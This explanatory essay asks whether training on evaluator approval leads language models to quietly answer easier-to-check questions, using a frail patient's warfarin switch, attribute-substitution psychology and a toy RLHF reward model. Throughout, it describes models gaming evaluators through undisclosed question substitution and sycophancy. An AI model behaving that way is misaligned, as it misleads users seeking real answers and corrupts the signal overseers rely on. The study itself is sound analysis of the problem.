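# Do AI models answer the questions their evaluators can judge instead of the ones they were asked?

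## What it means for a model to answer a different question

A model substitutes a question when it answers something other than what the asker wanted to know and doesn't say so. Companies train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly by rewarding answers that an evaluator approves of. The hypothesis is that this training pushes models towards questions that their evaluators can judge with more confidence. The idea borrows from attribute substitution in psychology, where people asked to judge something hard unknowingly judge something related that comes to mind more easily.

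### A question about warfarin

Suppose a man asks a chatbot whether his mother should switch from warfarin, an older blood thinner, to one of the newer drugs. He tells it that she is 84, frail, and weighs 55 kilograms. He adds that she has atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat that raises the risk of stroke, and that she has taken warfarin for years with steady blood tests.

The reply explains how doctors dose apixaban, one of the newer drugs. The label from the FDA, the US drug regulator, recommends 2.5 milligrams twice a day for patients with at least two of three features: an age of 80 or more, a weight of 60 kilograms or less, and a serum creatinine (a blood measure of kidney function) of 1.5 milligrams per decilitre or more. The son's mother has two of them, so the reply gives that dose. All of this is correct, and a rater could check it against the label in a minute, but the son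 still doesn't know whether his mother should change drugs.

His question is much harder to mark. The FRAIL-AF trial took 1,330 frail patients aged 75 or over who were stable on warfarin-type drugs and randomly assigned them to stay on those drugs or switch to direct oral anticoagulants. Switching caused roughly one extra significant bleed for every 17 patients and made no difference to clots, according to *Navigating Anticoagulation Decisions in Atrial Fibrillation and Frailty Comorbidity*. Karakasis, Gómez-Huelgas and colleagues (2026), in *Switching from Vitamin K Antagonists to Direct Oral Anticoagulants*, pooled four studies covering 57,099 patients and found no significant difference in a combined measure of stroke, major bleeding and death (hazard ratio 1.18, 95% confidence interval 0.84 to 1.67). They rated the certainty of the evidence as low. European guidelines let a stable older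 patient stay on a warfarin-type drug, while the American ones make no recommendation for this group. Fabbri, Maestri and Muratori (2025), in *Anticoagulation in Frail Older Adults with Non-Valvular Atrial Fibrillation*, call the switch a complex decision that depends on the stability of the current treatment and the patient's bleeding risk and frailty.

The question can still be answered. A good reply would probably tell the son that a frail woman who is doing well on warfarin has little to gain from switching, and would say what could change that, such as erratic blood tests. But a rater couldn't check that reply against any line in a drug label.

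Real systems produce answers of roughly this kind. In *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care* (Normand, Borsi and colleagues, 2025), an expert clinician graded a model's medication reviews for 277 patients in England. For 49 of them, the model applied standard guidelines without adjusting them to the patient. One was a frail 80-year-old woman who had stopped taking aspirin, a statin and two other heart drugs nine months earlier. The model recommended restarting all four. *Position: Medical AI Neglects Real Treatment Outcomes* (Kaul and Khurshid, 2026) describes an 87-year-old woman whose swollen ankles were a side effect of one of her medicines. Her physician cut her dose of furosemide, a drug that drains excess fluid. OpenEvidence, a medical AI service, proposed raising it, in a plan it described as "guideline-directed". Kaul and Khurshid argue that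 grounding answers in guidelines can produce reasoning that is "merely defensible rather than accurate".

These cases are similar to the son's case but not identical. Both systems did recommend something for the patient, but they chose it by working out what the guideline prescribes for someone with her diagnoses. Neither study examines whether training for approval contributed to this, and there are more ordinary possible explanations. The NHS model saw only coded records, with no notes on what the patient wanted from her care, and the makers of OpenEvidence designed it to cite guidelines.

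### How approval becomes a training signal

A developer first trains a model to predict text, then fine-tunes it on example replies to instructions. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually comes after that. People see two replies to the same prompt and pick the better one. Human judgement is expensive, so developers use these comparisons to train a second model, the reward model, which then stands in for the people. They ask for comparisons instead of scores because people's scores are inconsistent, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) explains. The usual formula for fitting the reward model is

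P(people prefer A to B, given prompt x) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

where r is the reward model's score for a reply and σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. Equal scores mean a 50% chance that people prefer A. A lead of 2 points means about 88%. The developer then adjusts the original model so that its replies score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started. The survey *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) accordingly describes the reward model as a proxy for human preference. Some methods skip the reward model and train on the comparisons directly; Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, groups both kinds under preference fine-tuning.

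The evaluator is whoever or whatever scores the answer: a paid rater, a user, an expert, a debate judge or another model. Approval means the evaluator judges the answer favourably.

The formula includes the prompt, the replies and the preferences, but it has no term for what the son wanted to know or whether the reply was true. Both count only as far as the evaluator noticed them. The formula also has no term for how sure the evaluator was, so a hesitant choice counts as much as a firm one. Confidence can still affect the scores through how consistently raters agree. Raters who can check the dosing reply will tend to favour it every time, whereas raters who are unsure about a reply on switching will split, and split votes bring the two scores closer together.

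### The four links

The hypothesis is really a chain of four claims:

1. The answer addresses a different question from the intended one.
2. The evaluator judges that other question with more confidence.
3. Optimization for approval caused the shift.
4. The answer does not disclose the shift.

Evidence for one link says little about the rest, and most studies bear on only one.

Judging whether a reply answers a different question (link 1) requires a standard for what the asker intended, and the natural one is how a competent reader would understand the request. By that standard, the dosing reply answers a different question, because even if everything in it is true, the son knows no better whether his mother should change drugs. Mathematicians have seen the same thing in AI answers to Paul Erdős's open problems, some of which correctly prove a reading of the problem that nobody had in mind.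 The standard is harder to apply to partial answers. Reasonable graders will disagree, for example, about a reply that gives the dosing rule and half a sentence on bleeding risk.

Link 2, the evaluator's confidence, depends on who the evaluator is. A lay rater may feel sure when judging an answer about the dose but not one about the switch. A geriatrician who runs a warfarin clinic may feel equally sure about both, and training on her verdicts would then give a model no incentive to avoid the son's question.

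To establish link 3, the cause, someone has to compare a model before and after the optimization, or compare it with an otherwise identical model that didn't go through it. The dosing reply alone isn't enough because many other things could produce it. The model might be imitating web text about blood thinners, which is full of dosing tables, or the developer may have told it not to give individual medical advice.

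Link 4, non-disclosure, is the easiest to check, since it depends only on the text of the reply. It also causes much of the harm. If the reply included a note that it had not addressed the switch, the son would know to ask someone else.

### Look-alikes

A model may answer a different question from the son's because it can't answer his. It can recite dosing rules, which appear almost word for word in many documents, but weighing FRAIL-AF against one woman's history is harder. The reply would look the same as one shaped by what the evaluator can judge, even though the evaluator had no influence on it. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) studies a version of this problem with ambiguous questions, such as who voiced the snake in *The Jungle Book*. Such a question can have several valid readings, and a model may be able to answer only some of them, so the same words can in effect pose different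 problems for two models.

Questions that are easy to answer are often also easy to judge, which is probably the biggest difficulty in testing the hypothesis. But some questions are easy in only one of these ways. A timetable that fits the mother's tablets into two sittings a day without breaking any spacing rule might be hard to work out, but it's easy to check. A question about a rare drug interaction may be easy for a model that remembers it from a single case report, but hard for a rater who has no means of finding that report. If training moves a model towards problems like the timetable, ability can't be the reason. A cruder check is to instruct the same model to weigh only the switch. If it does this well but still gives the son a dosing rule when he asks in his own words, inability is not the explanation.

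The son may also have asked badly. If he had written only "What about apixaban for Mum at her age?", a reply about dosing would be a fair reading of an ambiguous prompt. Queries often leave out details that matter. In *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026) collected 203 cases in which researchers reworded a query after seeing an AI agent's answer, and in 176 of them the final wording contained information that the first had lacked. They then removed such details, such as a time period or a technical term, from benchmark queries, gave the less specific versions to three research agents, and scored the answers against the full queries. The answers covered less of what the full queries asked for, but their citations supported their claims about as well as before, so checking the sources alone would not have revealed the problem. Most often the agents did not indicate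 that anything was missing. Wen and colleagues warn users that they may get "a well-cited answer to a broader or different question".

That is link 1 without link 3, because the experimenters caused the shift by deleting words. A control would be to spell the question out in full and check whether the model still answers a different one. But training for approval could also affect which reading a model picks when a question is ambiguous. Saparina and Lapata (2025) note in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* that models often commit to one interpretation implicitly, and they train models to list the readings with an answer to each. A model that chose the dosing reading because raters had liked dosing answers would be both misreading the question and substituting another for it.

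A reply that openly narrows the question is not question substitution. Suppose the reply first tells the son that it can't judge the switch without his mother's blood test record and bleeding history, then gives the dose she would take if her doctor did decide on apixaban. The medical content is the same as in the original reply, but link 4 is gone. A closing line about consulting a doctor wouldn't remove link 4, because the son would still believe that he has his answer and needs only a doctor's approval. Stating the narrowing openly doesn't make the reply more useful, though. In three of the four conditions tested by Wen and colleagues, agents that stated an assumption and carried on lost more quality than agents that noticed nothing. The researchers suggest that this may be because agents notice a gap mainly when it is large.

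The last look-alike is sycophancy, the tendency of a model to flatter users and agree with their views. Suppose the son had written that he was sure his mother should be on the newer drugs, and the model had agreed that she should switch. That reply may be wrong and meant to win approval, but it answers the intended question, so link 1 fails. Sycophancy and substitution can occur together, for example if the model avoids the question of switching because an honest reply would contradict the son.

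Sycophancy also gives a reason for caution about link 3. Researchers have commonly blamed it on RLHF and similar methods. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three open models at every stage of training on three sycophancy benchmarks. Before any preference training, the models' sycophancy scores were already at least 92% of what they were afterward. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. These are small models, of 3 to 8 billion parameters, and the example replies used in fine-tuning can themselves come from models that have been through preference training, so evaluators' approval may have influenced the tested models earlier, through those replies. Still, a habit that pleases evaluators need not have come from optimizing for their approval, and this applies to the dosing reply as much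 as to flattery.

### Sure and right are different things

Evaluator confidence is how sure an evaluator is of a verdict, and evaluator accuracy is how often the verdict is right. In *Insights into diagnostic errors in endocrinology*, physicians' median confidence was 8 out of 10 both on the cases they solved and on the cases they got wrong. *Exploring confidence in recognizing oral cancer among dentists and dental students* reports that accuracy fell from 70% on one case to 35% on another, while mean confidence fell only from 7.2 to 6.3 out of 10. The task of rating research is closer to a rater's work than diagnosis is, and *LLMs learn scientific taste from institutional traces across the social sciences* (2026) reports a correlation of only 0.056 between experts' confidence and whether their ratings were correct.

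Confidence is sometimes more informative than this. *Impact of Diagnostic Confidence, Perceived Difficulty, and Clinical Experience* found a strong association between clinicians' confidence and their accuracy in spotting facial melanoma. Still, the accuracy of confident clinicians was only 4 to 7 percentage points above the overall accuracy in the three test settings.

So a high error rate among raters does not establish link 2. Raters who firmly but wrongly believe that the newer blood thinners suit everybody would confidently approve a reply telling the son to switch his mother to one. Their false positive rate, the share of wrong answers they accept as right, would be high. But the model would not need to switch to a question about dosing to win approval, because these raters would approve a bad answer to the intended question.

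Careful raters who know that the trials conflict would hesitate over any reply about switching and be sure about the dosing rule, and they would be justified in both. They are better raters by any ordinary standard, but if the hypothesis is right, they are the ones who would push the model towards dosing, unless their instructions have them check first whether the reply addresses the question. More fact-checking wouldn't fix this, since the rater who approved the dosing reply got every fact right. To test link 2, a study has to ask evaluators how sure they are about answers to both questions, and record that separately from whether their judgments were correct.

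## Psychology experiments on substituted questions

People also sometimes answer a different question from the one they were asked. In some psychology experiments the person answering loses track of the question, and in others the audience does. These experiments are relevant to whether an answer can shift to a related question (link 1) without anyone remarking on it (link 4). They offer no evidence on whether training for approval causes such a shift (link 3), because none of them involved AI or that kind of training.

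### Judging one thing by another

In the 1970s the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed that people judge uncertain things with a few mental shortcuts, which they called heuristics without defining the word exactly. Kahneman and Frederick (2002) supplied a definition in *Representativeness Revisited*: a person judges by heuristic when she means to assess one attribute of something (the target attribute) but assesses a related attribute that comes to mind more readily (the heuristic attribute). Psychologists call the ease with which something comes to mind its accessibility.

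Someone with no figures on what share of long-distance relationships break up within a year can still tell at once whether examples of quick break-ups come to mind, and if asked for the share, she may turn that impression into a percentage. Kahneman's *Maps of Bounded Rationality* also gives a visual example. Two horses in a picture are the same size on the page, but the picture suggests depth, so one looks bigger. People who try to report the size on the page end up reporting the size in the scene.

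Substitution also occurs only when people fail to catch it. In Kahneman's account, people first form a quick impression of an attribute other than the one they were asked about. They then fail to correct it through slower, deliberate thinking because the two attributes are closely associated. People who notice the mismatch adjust their answer or drop it.

An experimenter can't see which question a person is really answering, but can test for substitution with a method that Kahneman and Frederick call the heuristic elicitation design. One group judges a set of items on the target attribute, which is the one the question asks about. A separate group judges the same items on the heuristic attribute, which is the one the experimenter suspects people use instead. If the first group is really answering the second group's question, the two sets of answers should match, even where the right answers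 would differ.

Kahneman and Tversky had run such an experiment in 1973, with a fictitious graduate student called Tom W. Their sketch described him as intelligent but not creative, orderly, a dull writer with a taste for corny puns and science fiction, and not much interested in other people. One group ranked nine fields of study by how closely Tom resembled a typical student in each. Another group estimated the relative sizes of the fields. A third group, all psychology graduate students, ranked the fields by how likely Tom was to be studying them. The experimenters told this third group that a psychologist had written the sketch when Tom was in high school, using personality tests of doubtful validity.

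With evidence that poor, a sensible forecaster would mostly ignore the sketch and predict the big fields. Kahneman and Tversky had written the sketch to fit the small fields, so the similarity rankings and the estimated sizes correlated at -.65. The likelihood rankings should therefore have correlated negatively with the similarity rankings, but the correlation was .97.

They got much the same result with Linda, a bright and outspoken philosophy graduate who had cared about discrimination and joined antinuclear demonstrations. People ranked eight descriptions of her present life, either by how well each fitted her or by how probable it was. One was "bank teller" and another was a bank teller active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable than the first, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller:

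P(teller and feminist) ≤ P(teller)

Yet 89% of the people judging probability and 85% of those judging fit ranked the feminist bank teller higher. Across all eight descriptions, the two sets of average rankings correlated at .99.

A high correlation doesn't by itself show that people answered the wrong question. In another study with this design, people rated the home team's chance of winning each of 20 basketball games, and later rated how strong the teams were. The correlation was again .99, but a good forecaster would also rely on team strength. The Tom W. study is better evidence because a person who answered the target question properly would have given nearly the opposite ranking.

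Even the Tom W. study can't identify which individuals substituted one question for the other, because the .97 is a correlation between group averages over nine fields, and different people supplied the two sets of rankings. The averages were widely spread, which suggests that people within each group mostly agreed. The study also didn't measure whether people were aware of substituting.

### Did they just understand the question differently?

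The people judging probability may have thought that "likely" meant something like "fitting". If so, they answered the question as they understood it and didn't substitute another. A model that misreads an ambiguous prompt would be doing the same thing.

Kahneman accepts that this may be true in some cases. Someone asked who will probably win a basketball game can reasonably take the question to be which team is stronger. He doesn't think it is true in general, because educated people's concept of probability isn't the same as similarity, and they can tell the size of a picture from the size of the thing in it. He thinks they understand the question but don't notice that they have answered a different one.

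An older survey lends him some support. Kahneman and Frederick recount that the research programme began with 84 people at the 1969 meetings of two psychology societies, who answered questions about how far they would trust results from small samples. They trusted them too much, even though several had written statistics textbooks and most could have worked out the right answers with a quick calculation. It's hard to believe that they didn't understand the questions.

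The rival reading is more plausible for Linda. Someone who sees "bank teller" in the same list as "bank teller and active in the feminist movement" might take the shorter phrase to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. Ranking the feminist teller higher would then not be a mistake. But this can't explain why the rankings of the other six descriptions also matched, and it doesn't obviously apply to Tom W., where the nine fields don't overlap in this way.

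### The dating question

The Tom W. and Linda experiments don't test whether accessibility causes the substitution. A test would have to make an attribute come to mind more easily and check whether people's answers then depend on it more. *The Context Paradox in Attitude Surveys* (Strack, Martin and Schwarz, 1987) reports such a test with 180 students at the University of Illinois. The students rated how happy they were with life in general and wrote down how often they normally went out on a date. When the happiness question came first, the two answers were unrelated (a correlation of -.12). When the dating question came first, the correlation was .66. Kahneman and Frederick later used this result as an example of how almost any attribute can become a heuristic attribute if something has just called it to mind.

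A third group in Strack and colleagues' study bears on the rival reading. These students also answered the dating question first, but an introduction told them that the researchers wanted to learn about two areas of life. The correlation between their two answers fell to .15. The explanation is that people in conversation try not to repeat themselves, so students who had just reported on their dating took "life in general" to mean the rest of their lives. In a smaller experiment with 40 German students, ratings of happiness with life and satisfaction with life correlated at .91 when the questions simply appeared in the questionnaire, and at .59 when an introduction presented them as two aspects of well-being.

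A single introductory sentence can therefore change how people interpret a question. Strack and colleagues allow that the dating question could have worked in this way. The .66 correlation could have arisen because information fresh in mind changed which facts people drew on, or because it changed what they took the question to mean.

A bigger problem with this line of evidence is that a closely related finding didn't replicate. In 1991 Schwarz, Strack and Mai asked 100 people how satisfied they were with their relationship and with their life as a whole. The correlation between the two answers was .67 when the relationship question came first and .32 when it came second. In *Many Labs 2*, Klein and colleagues (2018) repeated this with 7,460 people from many sites and found correlations of .38 and .44, a small difference in the opposite direction. The original participants hadn't answered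 any earlier questions, so the fairest comparison is with the 470 people in the replication who got this task first. For them the correlation was .41 in both orders.

The 1991 study's entry in FORRT's online atlas of replications, *Assimilation and Contrast Effects in Part-Whole Question Sequences*, lists no other replication attempt. But *The Short-Term Stability of Life Satisfaction Judgments* supports the same conclusion. In its survey data, people rated their life satisfaction more than once in the same interview, and the questions in between had only small effects on the final rating.

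Klein and colleagues did not rerun the dating study, which found a larger effect than the one on relationships. But it had only 60 students in each group, and the effect in the most similar study disappeared in a repeat with a sample more than seventy times as large. The dating result is probably weak evidence until someone repeats it.

The failure casts doubt on how easily an earlier question can make people use a new heuristic attribute, but not on the rest of the idea. In the same project, people imagined getting a goodbye gift from a friend. They rated the friend as more generous for giving an expensive scarf than for giving a coat that cost more but was cheap for a coat (5.50 against 4.61 on a scale from 0 to 6). This looks a lot like substitution, with people judging the gift's rank among similar items instead of what the friend spent. But no separate group rated the gifts on rank,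 and these people may never have taken generosity to mean cost. The matching rankings for Tom W. and Linda don't depend on question order.

### Listeners who miss the switch

Nobody scored the answers in these experiments. For the hypothesis about AI, the listener's reaction matters as much as the speaker's behavior, because training rewards approval. In *The Artful Dodger*, Rogers and Norton (2011) studied how listeners react when a politician answers a question he would rather have been asked.

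Listeners followed a mock political debate in which the first speaker answered a question about education. The second speaker then gave a speech about universal health care, which was identical in every version of the debate. The question he was asked differed between versions. It was about health care (so that he answered directly), the illegal drug problem (a similar topic) or the War on Terror (a dissimilar one). Afterwards the listeners picked the topic of the second speaker's question from four options.

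As a check, Rogers and Norton asked 48 other people to read the speech and choose which of the four questions it fitted best, and 94% chose health care. The speech was clear enough that anyone who compared it with the drug question could have seen that they didn't match.

| Study | Listeners | Recalled the question after a direct answer | Recalled the question after an answer to a similar one |
|---|---|---|---|
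| 1 | 333 | 88% with no special instructions | 39% with no special instructions; 25% if attending to whether they liked the speakers; 69% if attending to whether the speakers answered |
| 2 | 243 | 82% | 54% (and 70% after an answer to a dissimilar question) |
| 3 | 275 | 84%, whether the answer was fluent or halting | 67% |
| 4 | 288 | 85%, or 95% with the question on screen | 39%, or 88% with the question on screen |

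In the first study, 40% of those who heard the drug question later reported that it had been about health care, the subject of the speaker's answer. Telling listeners to watch for whether the speakers answered raised recall of the question from 39% to 69%, but nearly a third still couldn't name it. Those who had voted in the 2008 election did no better than those who hadn't.

Rogers and Norton think that listeners miss dodges because they are busy deciding whether they like the speaker. Their evidence is that telling people to do this made no significant difference to recall (25%, against 39% with no instructions). This evidence is fairly weak, because each group had about 50 people and the study could easily have missed a real difference. Rogers and Norton acknowledge that the explanation needs more research.

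Recall is also an imperfect measure of noticing a dodge. A listener who had forgotten the question could guess from the speech that it was about health care, which would be right after a direct answer and wrong after a dodge. Such guesses could explain some of the gap between 88% and 39%, even if the two groups remembered the question equally badly. This hardly matters for catching a dodge, because someone who has to infer the question from the answer has nothing to compare the answer with. A bigger problem is that a listener can remember the question and still never consider whether the speaker answered it.

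The second study suggests that this happens. Listeners rated how much they trusted and liked the speaker, and how honest and capable he seemed, on scales from 1 to 6. He averaged 3.46 when he answered directly and 3.28 when he answered the similar question, which was not a significant difference. When the question had been about the War on Terror, he averaged 2.75, and listeners who remembered the question tended to rate him lower (a correlation of -.49 between recall and rating). Recall and rating were not related after the similar question (.08). A little over half of the listeners in that group knew that the question had been about drugs, and they rated him about as well as the others did.

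Either they never compared the answer with the question, or they did and thought health care was close enough. Rogers and Norton describe the lack of disapproval as accompanying the failure to detect the dodge, but this result suggests a looser connection, because an evaluator who remembers the question may not penalize an answer to a similar one.

### When dodging earns more

The third study compared a dodge with an honest but poorly delivered answer. Some listeners saw the speaker get the health care question and give his usual answer with pauses, "um"s and "uh"s added. They rated him 2.78 on average. Others saw him give the same answer smoothly in response to the drug question and rated him 3.24 on average, about four-tenths of a standard deviation higher.

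This is the most relevant of these results to training, but it's easy to overstate. A smooth answer to the health care question averaged 3.31, about the same as the smooth dodge, so changing the question did not itself raise the speaker's rating. The halting answer scored lower because of its delivery. The study also had no halting dodge, so it doesn't show whether stumbling lowers ratings as much when the speaker answers the wrong question. It does establish that a speaker who can only stumble through the intended question may win more approval by switching to one he can answer well. People presumably stumble most on hard questions.

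The fourth study tried a remedy by keeping the text of each question on screen while the speakers answered, as television networks sometimes do in real debates. Listeners' recall of the question after the dodge rose from 39% to 88%, close to the 95% recall after a direct answer. Rogers and Norton warn that a vague caption such as "the economy" could help a dodger, because his answer may fit the caption without fitting the question. The 88% also needs some caution because listeners with the caption had much longer to memorize the question. The study measured only recall, not whether listeners then thought less of the speaker, which is what matters for a training signal.

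All four studies used the same health care speech, so it's unclear how well the numbers would generalize to other topics. They weren't very stable even with the same speech. After watching the same video, 39% of listeners could name the drug question in the first study and 67% could in the third. The effect went in the same direction every time, though.

### What carries over to a trained model

Suppose again that a rater approves the reply about apixaban doses. Her job was to judge whether it helped the son decide about his mother's treatment. If she instead judged whether the dose matched the label, because that was easier to assess, she did what Kahneman and Frederick describe. The model's reply is more like the politician's speech. Either the rater or the model can switch questions without the other doing so. For example, a rater can judge the wrong attribute of a reply that does address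 the son's question.

Both lines of research suggest that a substitute has to be close to the original question. Kahneman's respondents accepted an impression when it was closely associated with the target, and the debate audience accepted an answer about health care more readily when the question was about drugs than when it was about terrorism. If approval does pull a model away from the son's question, it should pull it towards a related topic such as dosing. A reply about how chemists discovered warfarin would be just as easy to check, but a rater would be much more likely to notice that it didn't answer the question. Raters do have an advantage over the debate audience because they can normally see the prompt while they read, as participants could in the fourth study.

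The comparison doesn't extend to the answerer's state of mind. The person judging Tom W. sincerely believes she has answered the question, while a politician who dodges knows he hasn't. A trained model can substitute one question for another without either the mistaken belief or the intent to evade. If replies about dosing score higher than replies about the switch, training makes dosing replies more likely, whatever the model represents about the son's question. So these experiments give no reason to think that a model that substitutes questions is confused or evasive.

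The experiments also place the difficulty with the person answering, whereas the hypothesis places it with the evaluator. Attribute substitution depends on what comes easily to the person answering, so it fits the inability look-alike rather well. The halting speaker is a similar case, since what he gains from dodging depends on how well he can answer the question he was asked.

Neither line of work tested whether evaluator confidence causes a speaker's choice, so link 2 remains untested here. The people judging Tom W. had no evaluator to please. Rogers and Norton scripted the debate, so the speaker made no choice. They also didn't ask listeners how sure they were of their ratings. Their results suggest that substitution can win approval without link 2. Listeners accepted the health care answer because they didn't hold the speaker to the question, and there was no sign that they found health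 care easier to judge than drug policy.

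## A simple model of when approval rewards substitution

Training for approval can cause substitution (link 3) only if a reply to the wrong question sometimes earns more approval than a reply to the right one. The arithmetic below shows when that would happen. Its numbers are invented, and it assumes link 2, because the rater finds one question easier to judge than the other. It isn't evidence that real raters behave this way.

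### Approval for two replies

The son wants to know whether his mother should switch from warfarin to apixaban. A chatbot can answer that, or it can tell him the dose of apixaban instead. Assume it would be right about the switch 60% of the time and about the dose 95% of the time.

The rater finds advice about changing drugs hard to judge, so she approves 60% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones. With the drug label in front of her, she approves 90% of right doses and 20% of wrong ones. Expected approval is then

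direct reply: 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.56

dosing reply: 0.95 × 0.9 + 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.865

Sometimes she will notice that the dosing reply doesn't answer the son's question. If she notices in a share d of cases and then approves the reply only 10% of the time, its overall approval rate is 0.865 − 0.765d. This is higher than the direct reply's 0.56 as long as d is below about 40%. When d is 30%, the dosing reply's rate is about 0.64, a lead of 0.0755. Noticing here means marking the reply down, which is more than Rogers and Norton's listeners did when they could name the question that the speaker had dodged.

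Making the chatbot better at answering the son's question might not help, because this rater gives even a flawless answer about changing drugs only 0.6. If she notices the switch to dosing less than about 35% of the time, the dosing reply scores higher on average than that flawless answer.

A rater with more expertise would reduce the incentive to substitute but might not remove it. A geriatrician might judge advice about changing drugs as reliably as she judges doses, approving 90% of right answers and 20% of wrong ones. The direct reply would then earn 0.62, still slightly less than the 0.64 for answering about the dose instead. Her expertise would remove the part of the incentive that comes from the rater's uncertainty, but some would remain because the chatbot is more often right about the dose. In practice she would probably also notice more switches, and if she noticed more than 32%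 of them, the incentive would disappear.

The rater's uncertainty alone also creates little incentive to substitute. If the chatbot were right about the dose only 60% of the time, the original rater would have to notice fewer than about 12% of switches for substitution to earn more approval. Most of the incentive in this example comes from the combination of a chatbot that is usually right about the dose and a rater who can tell.

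The result also depends heavily on what a rater does when she is unsure. A more generous rater might approve 90% of right answers about changing drugs and 80% of wrong ones. She is just as bad at telling them apart, but the direct reply now scores 0.86, and substitution scores higher only if she notices fewer than 1% of switches. Raters' doubt therefore encourages a chatbot to avoid a question only if it leads them to withhold approval.

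The same numbers apply to disclosure (link 4). Suppose the model tells the son that its dosing reply doesn't address the change. The rater then knows about the switch, and if she treats it like any other she has spotted, the reply earns 0.1. Training on her verdicts would then favour non-disclosure. It would favour disclosure if she approved such replies more than about 64% of the time, so how raters are instructed to judge openly narrowed answers could matter a great deal.

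### The opposite drift

A rater who can check an answer can also reject it when it is wrong. If the chatbot gets the dose right only half the time, the dosing reply earns 0.55 when the rater misses every switch and about 0.42 when she notices 30% of them. Both are below the 0.56 the chatbot earns without switching. If she notices 30% of switches, the chatbot has to get the dose right roughly 80% of the time before switching earns more.

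A weak chatbot can even gain by switching the other way. Suppose the son had asked for the dose, and the chatbot gets doses right only 20% of the time. An honest attempt earns 0.34. If it instead answers whether to change drugs, and is also right only 20% of the time, it earns 0.52 when the rater misses the switch and 0.39 on average when she notices 30% of switches. It gains because the rater approves half of the wrong answers about changing drugs, not because it is better at that question.

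The calculation therefore predicts that approval will push a model towards questions the evaluator can check if the model answers those well, and towards questions the evaluator can't check if it answers the checkable ones badly. Over a wide range in between, neither switch increases expected approval. If the chatbot is right 60% of the time about changing drugs, that range runs from about 32% to 80% accuracy on doses.

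The second direction requires the rater to be accurate as well as confident. A rater who confidently approved 90% of right doses and 80% of wrong ones would reward the dosing reply even from the chatbot that gets half its doses wrong (0.63 against 0.56, with 30% of switches noticed).

### How training turns a small lead into a habit

A lead of 0.0755 looks too small to matter, but training can magnify it. In the usual set-up, which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, describe, the penalty for drifting from the starting model is a number β times the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model's probabilities have moved. A small β means strong training. The best possible trade-off between reward and penalty gives each reply a probability proportional to

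starting probability × exp(reward / β)

If every dosing reply earns the same reward and so does every direct reply, this becomes a rule about odds:

new odds of switching = old odds × exp(reward gap / β)

Suppose the starting model gives the dose in 5% of its replies, or odds of 1 to 19. With β = 0.05, the gap of 0.0755 multiplies those odds by about 4.5, and the share of dosing replies rises to 19%. With the same rater and replies but β = 0.02, the gap multiplies the starting odds by about 44, and the share rises to 70%.

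The penalty does little here because the starting model already gives dosing replies now and then. Raising their share from 5% to 100% incurs a penalty of β × ln 20, which is 0.15 at the larger β but only 0.06 at the smaller one, less than the gain of 0.0755. *ARMOR* (2026) describes a similar weakness in real training runs: a model can collapse onto a few shortcuts while incurring little penalty, provided that the starting model already used them. Under this rule, a starting model that never gave a dosing reply would never learn to give one, since multiplying zero odds leaves zero. But some developers now train without the KL penalty, as Dymetman (2026) notes in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, which leaves nothing in the objective to keep the model near its starting behavior.

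The odds rule hides a strong assumption, which is that all replies of one kind earn the same. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the general case, in which rewards vary from reply to reply. (They write β for what is here 1/β.) A behavior becomes more common exactly when the replies that show it have a higher average value of exp(reward/β). When training is weak, that comes down to comparing average rewards. When training is strong, a few replies with very high rewards can decide the result. The invented numbers give very different answers depending on what the reward can tell apart:

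| What the reward reflects | Dosing replies after training, β = 0.05 | Dosing replies after training, β = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Average approval for that kind of reply | 19% | 70% |
| Expected approval of each reply, if noticing a switch is pure luck | 20% | 62% |
| Expected approval of each reply, if raters always notice some switches and never notice others | 96% | over 99% |
| A fixed yes or no for each reply | 5.6% | 5.6% |

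The third row is the worrying one. If some dosing replies reliably pass as answers to the son's question, training favours those replies in particular, and a high average rate of noticing no longer prevents substitution.

The shift towards dosing replies in the last row is surprisingly small. Dymetman proves that with a yes-or-no reward, ever stronger training leads in the ideal case to the starting model with the rejected replies removed and the approved ones in their old proportions. Since 56% of direct replies and 64% of dosing replies pass, removing the rejected ones hardly changes the mix. But real networks can't represent this ideal exactly, and Dymetman argues that strong training then drives them towards a handful of outputs that reliably pass. A chatbot that can't predict which advice about changing drugs will pass might therefore give doses instead.

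Experiments give some support for the direction of these effects, though they tested sycophancy, not substitution. For each of many prompts, Shapira and colleagues had public reward models score 64 replies that agreed with a user's mistake and 64 that corrected it. On roughly 30 to 40% of prompts, the agreeing replies scored higher on average. The researchers then sampled several new replies per prompt and kept the one with the highest score. As they sampled more, the reply they kept agreed with the user more often on the prompts where agreement had scored higher, and less often on the rest. Their theory assumes unlimited preference data and perfect optimization, so it predicts the direction of a change in behavior better than its size.

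### What unsure raters do to the signal

Developers mostly collect comparisons, not approvals. Rearranging the usual formula for fitting a reward model, known as the Bradley-Terry model, gives the reward gap in terms of p, the chance that raters prefer the first reply:

reward gap = ln(p / (1 − p))

When raters are unsure, their votes split and produce a weak signal. If raters prefer replies with one feature 60% of the time, that feature has a gap of 0.41. If they prefer replies with another feature 90% of the time, its gap is 2.20, more than five times as large. With β = 1, training multiplies the odds of the first feature by 1.5 and of the second by 9. (These gaps are on a different scale from approval rates, so the values of β aren't comparable with the earlier ones.)

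A weak signal also slows training. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (Razin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a reward model gives nearly the same score to all the replies a model is likely to produce, training is slow, even if the reward model ranks every pair correctly. In the invented example, right and wrong answers about changing drugs score 0.6 and 0.5, while right and wrong doses score 0.9 and 0.2. If the model is right equally often on both, the variance of the reward is 49 times larger for doses.

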